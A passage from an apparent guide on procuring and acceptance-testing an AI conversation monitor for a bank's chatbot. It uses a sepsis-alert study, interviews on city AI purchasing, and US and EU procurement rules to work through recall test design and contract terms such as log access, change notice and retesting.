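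The 60% also leaves some patients out. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. At Michigan they made up 30% of all cases. If they count as missed, recall there falls to

70% × 60% = 42%

A hospital should know about the exclusion of patients who arrive with sepsis before it decides how much to rely on the alert, even though those patients arguably don't need a prediction. All four health systems had tuned the model, so the study gives no evidence about hospitals that install it without tuning it. The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died.

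### Purchases that escape review

Hospitals knew they were adopting a sepsis alert, but public bodies sometimes acquire AI without the knowledge of the people responsible for it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), asking how their cities buy AI applications such as chatbots and police technology. A city would buy a monitor under the same rules.

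A full purchase has up to six steps, including a public request for proposals, scoring by a committee and negotiation of a contract. Most AI reached the cities in other ways. In some cities, employees could buy anything below a certain price with a city payment card without telling anyone. Free services and donated software often were not reviewed because they cost nothing. A city could also join a contract that another government had negotiated, usually without changing its terms. Suppliers sometimes added AI features to software a city already used.

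Price is a poor guide to the risk of AI, so price limits meant to save reviewers' time for the riskiest purchases can miss risky tools. One employee used a free transcription service that might have passed residents' information to its supplier. A company that reviews only what it pays for would likewise miss open-source evaluations and the central team's own tools, which are free. It should review any tool that reads customers' conversations or can block a reply or a release, whatever the price. At least one of the cities already sent everything from an outside company, including gifts, through a central review.

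A review helps only if the buyer can get answers. These cities often had to sign a contract before they could try the product, and suppliers commonly refused to share their models or training data, which they regarded as trade secrets. Some also refused to give accuracy figures by demographic group. Others would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data, although answering would probably not reveal a trade secret.

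When suppliers did provide figures, employees often didn't know how to interpret them. One privacy specialist's department asked for a standard measure of accuracy but had nobody who could say what value was acceptable. Each supplier also tested its products on its own data, so nobody could compare products from different suppliers. The supplier of a gunshot detector gave one city no results after installation, and staff had to devise their own measures.

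Reviewers' power to block a purchase also mattered. One IT director rejected a product because the supplier called basic performance figures "proprietary", and her city's policy allowed her to stop the purchase. In cities where reviewers could only advise, purchases often went ahead without answers to their questions.

Johnson and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, mostly in larger cities, and did not interview suppliers, who might have had good reasons for some refusals. The study is still strong evidence that a buyer cannot count on getting information after signing. Suppliers' published documents may not fill the gap. In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from law and civil society, some of whom worried that companies would document their most commendable models and leave out the riskiest.

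### What the rules for public buyers require

Several governments and standards bodies have written rules or model contract terms for buying AI. None of those below was written specifically for safety tools, and most do not bind a private bank, but a bank can copy the useful parts.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gives the most detail on testing. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for US federal agencies, issued it as memorandum M-25-22. It covers contracts that agencies put out for bids on or after 30 September 2025, except those for national security systems. Contracts must let the agency monitor and evaluate the product regularly. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data it has chosen itself. The data should resemble real use as closely as possible, and the supplier should not have access to it.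 The supplier may run the tests instead, but the agency must watch closely and get enough detail to check the results.

OMB only encourages agencies to follow other parts of the memorandum. For example, it suggests that agencies require a new version to meet performance standards before the supplier installs it, or require the supplier to return to the old version if the new one falls short.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many federal agencies, issued a contract clause for large language models in September 2026. According to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors must give 30 days' notice before they add or replace a model, and report within 72 hours any security incident that affects government data. They must also let the agency export its data in a standard format. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for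 new contracts* explains that the government can run its own automated assessments and suspend use of the model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a departure from GSA's existing regulations. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking and public comments will follow, so the terms could change.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement, last updated in 2025, are voluntary. A public body attaches the full version for high-risk systems, or a lighter one for others, to its main contract, which still has to cover matters such as payment and liability. IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard published in 2025, covers the buying process from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. A small organisation with no purchasing process may find it a useful outline.

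The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. A company that provides a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that cover its purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and how to collect and interpret its logs. This would apply to a supplier that sold the bank a model for assessing people's creditworthiness, but probably not to one that sold it a monitor for a customer-service chatbot. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to lending, and the later one to AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. Until then, a bank that wants this information has to ask for it in the contract.

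There is little evidence so far that any of these terms improve what agencies buy. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the US government's audit office (GAO), reviewed 13 purchases at four federal agencies. None of the four was systematically recording the lessons it had learned, such as those about testing requirements or data rights, and all four agreed to start.

### An acceptance test for the bank

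Suppose a supplier offers the bank a monitor and claims 90% recall. The bank first has to write down what counts as a problem, with examples, or it may end up in the same argument Michigan had with Epic. For instance, it has to say whether the monitor must flag the assistant for quoting a fee that is a day out of date. The bank also needs limits on flags per day and on delay, and a list of the data it is willing to send. The supplier should see these requirements before the trial, but not the test cases.

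The next question is how many real problems the test needs. To estimate a recall of *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the number is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

For a recall of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139

The bank's assistant now goes wrong in about one conversation in 1,000, so staff would have to read about 139,000 random conversations to find that many problems. The assistant handles this volume in less than three days, but reading it would cost $278,000 at $2 per conversation and take the bank's reviewers, who together can read 100 a day, almost four years.

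Most buyers will therefore use an enriched sample, which contains far more problems than ordinary traffic. The bank could collect 139 known problems from complaints, past incidents and corrected mistakes, and mix them with 1,000 ordinary conversations. Reading them all would cost about $2,300.

A sensible pass mark is at most 20 misses out of the 139 problems. A monitor with a true recall of 90% on such problems would pass about 96% of the time, and one with 80% recall would pass about 6%.

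Enriching the sample distorts precision badly. Suppose the monitor flags 125 of the 139 problems and 20 of the 1,000 ordinary conversations. Its precision in the test is

125 / (125 + 20) ≈ 86%

On the bank's live traffic, the same error rates give a precision of only about 4%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 86% figure, but the bank should ignore it.

The sample can also overstate recall, and no formula corrects for that. Known problems are the ones somebody noticed, and they may be easier for a monitor to catch too. For example, customers might complain about half of the assistant's mistakes, and the monitor might catch 95% of those but only 65% of the rest. A test built from complaints would then measure its recall as 95%, when the true figure is 80%.

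Searching more widely helps somewhat. The bank could take three days of traffic, or 150,000 conversations, and use the old monitor, a language model and customers' complaints to pick out the 3,000 most suspicious. Staff would read all of those, plus 3,000 chosen at random from the remaining 147,000. This would cost about $12,000 and would probably turn up problems that nobody had complained about. But even if the random 3,000 contained no problems, the rate among the 147,000 could still be as high as about one in 1,000, which would mean 147 hidden problems, about as many as the bank expects in the whole three days.

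An affordable test can therefore rule out a poor monitor, but it can't show that a good one catches 90% of all problems. The bank should record the result as "recall on known problems" and keep looking for problems the monitor misses after buying it.

The supplier may need some of the bank's conversations to tune its product. The bank can hand over older conversations and test on newer ones, much as the four health systems tuned Epic's second version on past patients before using it on new ones. The bank should replace any test case that the supplier or the bank's own central team has seen.

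A monitor that passes should run silently on live traffic for a week. A few reviewers should then try it for another week. They may discover, for instance, that they have to log in to a separate program every time they open a flag.

### Terms to agree before signing

Passing the test shows only how one version of the monitor worked at one time. The bank needs other contract terms to keep the monitor useful and make it replaceable. The 30-day and 72-hour limits below come from GSA's clause, and the rest are suggestions.

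| Term | What the bank should ask for | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | Every score and flag, with the time, the threshold and the version of the tool | Nobody can work out why the monitor missed a problem |
| Adjustable thresholds | A separate setting for each kind of problem, which the bank can change itself | The supplier's default setting floods reviewers or hides serious problems |
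| Notice of model changes | 30 days' written notice, and a way to return to the old version | Error rates change overnight and nobody knows why |
| Retesting | Access and time to repeat the test on hidden cases before each new version | The tool passes once and then gets worse |
| Error reporting | News of serious faults within 72 hours, including faults that other customers find | One customer discovers a fault while others go on relying on the tool |
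| Export of data | Logs, reviewers' decisions and settings in a standard format | The bank cannot afford to switch to a better tool |

The contract should mention logs by name. GSA's clause excludes metadata and logs from its definition of the data that a model produces for the government, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A contract that used the same definition might let the bank export its conversations but not the monitor's scores for them. The bank would need those scores, along with the reviewers' decisions, to test a replacement.

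A supplier may object to 30 days' notice because it sometimes has to repair a fault at once. GSA's clause has separate rules for emergencies, and the bank could accept urgent repairs as long as it can retest afterwards. The supplier may also rent its model from another company and get little warning itself. If that company withdraws a model, GSA's clause gives the contractor five business days to pass on the news. If the tool is a probe, the bank also needs notice from whoever runs the assistant's model, so that there is time to retrain the probe.

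Support needs the same attention. One city that Johnson and colleagues studied struggled to reach a supplier, then learned that its contract allowed only five phone calls. The bank should agree on how quickly someone will answer and whether that person can change the product, since a first-line help desk probably can't explain why the monitor ignores messages in Polish.

A buyer also needs to plan its exit before the purchase. Contractors under GSA's clause must delete any specially tuned models when a contract ends, unless the contracting officer tells them otherwise. That protects the government's data but could destroy a detector that took months to tune. A bank that wants to keep its tuned version has to agree on this at the start, along with the right to run the old and new monitors side by side for a month. It should also decide what would make it leave, such as the tool failing two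 retests in a row.

An internal central team can agree to the same terms in a page or two, signed by the managers of both teams. Being able to export records matters even inside one company, because the deploying team will still need them if the central team drops the tool or loses its budget.

If a bank can't get everything it asks for, retesting and notice of changes are probably the most valuable, because the bank can discover many other failures by repeating its own test.

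### Small deployers and shared testing

A small lender has fewer conversations and less influence over suppliers. If its assistant handles 500 conversations a day and goes wrong in one in 1,000, the lender will have one real problem every two days on average, so it will take about nine months to accumulate 139. It could test with only 20 problems, but a monitor that caught 18 of them might have a true recall anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

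Twenty such lenders could each contribute seven problems and have enough for a proper test. They could also share the cost of a specialist tester, as in Singapore's pilot. The city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted an outside body to vet products for them. Many already used model questions and contract terms from the GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments, although staff in smaller cities were less likely to know such help existed.

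Lenders may worry about giving customers' conversations to competitors. In the 2026 sepsis study, health systems avoided a similar difficulty by each running the same analysis on their own patients and sharing only the results. The lenders could do this too, if they first agreed on what counted as a problem and had someone check that they all labelled cases the same way.

Shared testing has weaknesses. The group would have to keep adding new cases, since suppliers would learn the old ones. Buyers may also treat a pass as proof that the tool will work for them, even though the lender with the most unusual customers has contributed only seven of the 140 cases.

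The sepsis thresholds suggest how to divide the work. The group can test whether a monitor works well, find out which kinds of problem it tends to miss, and negotiate with the supplier. Each lender still has to choose its own threshold, which it can base on a silent run of a week or two and the number of flags its staff can read.
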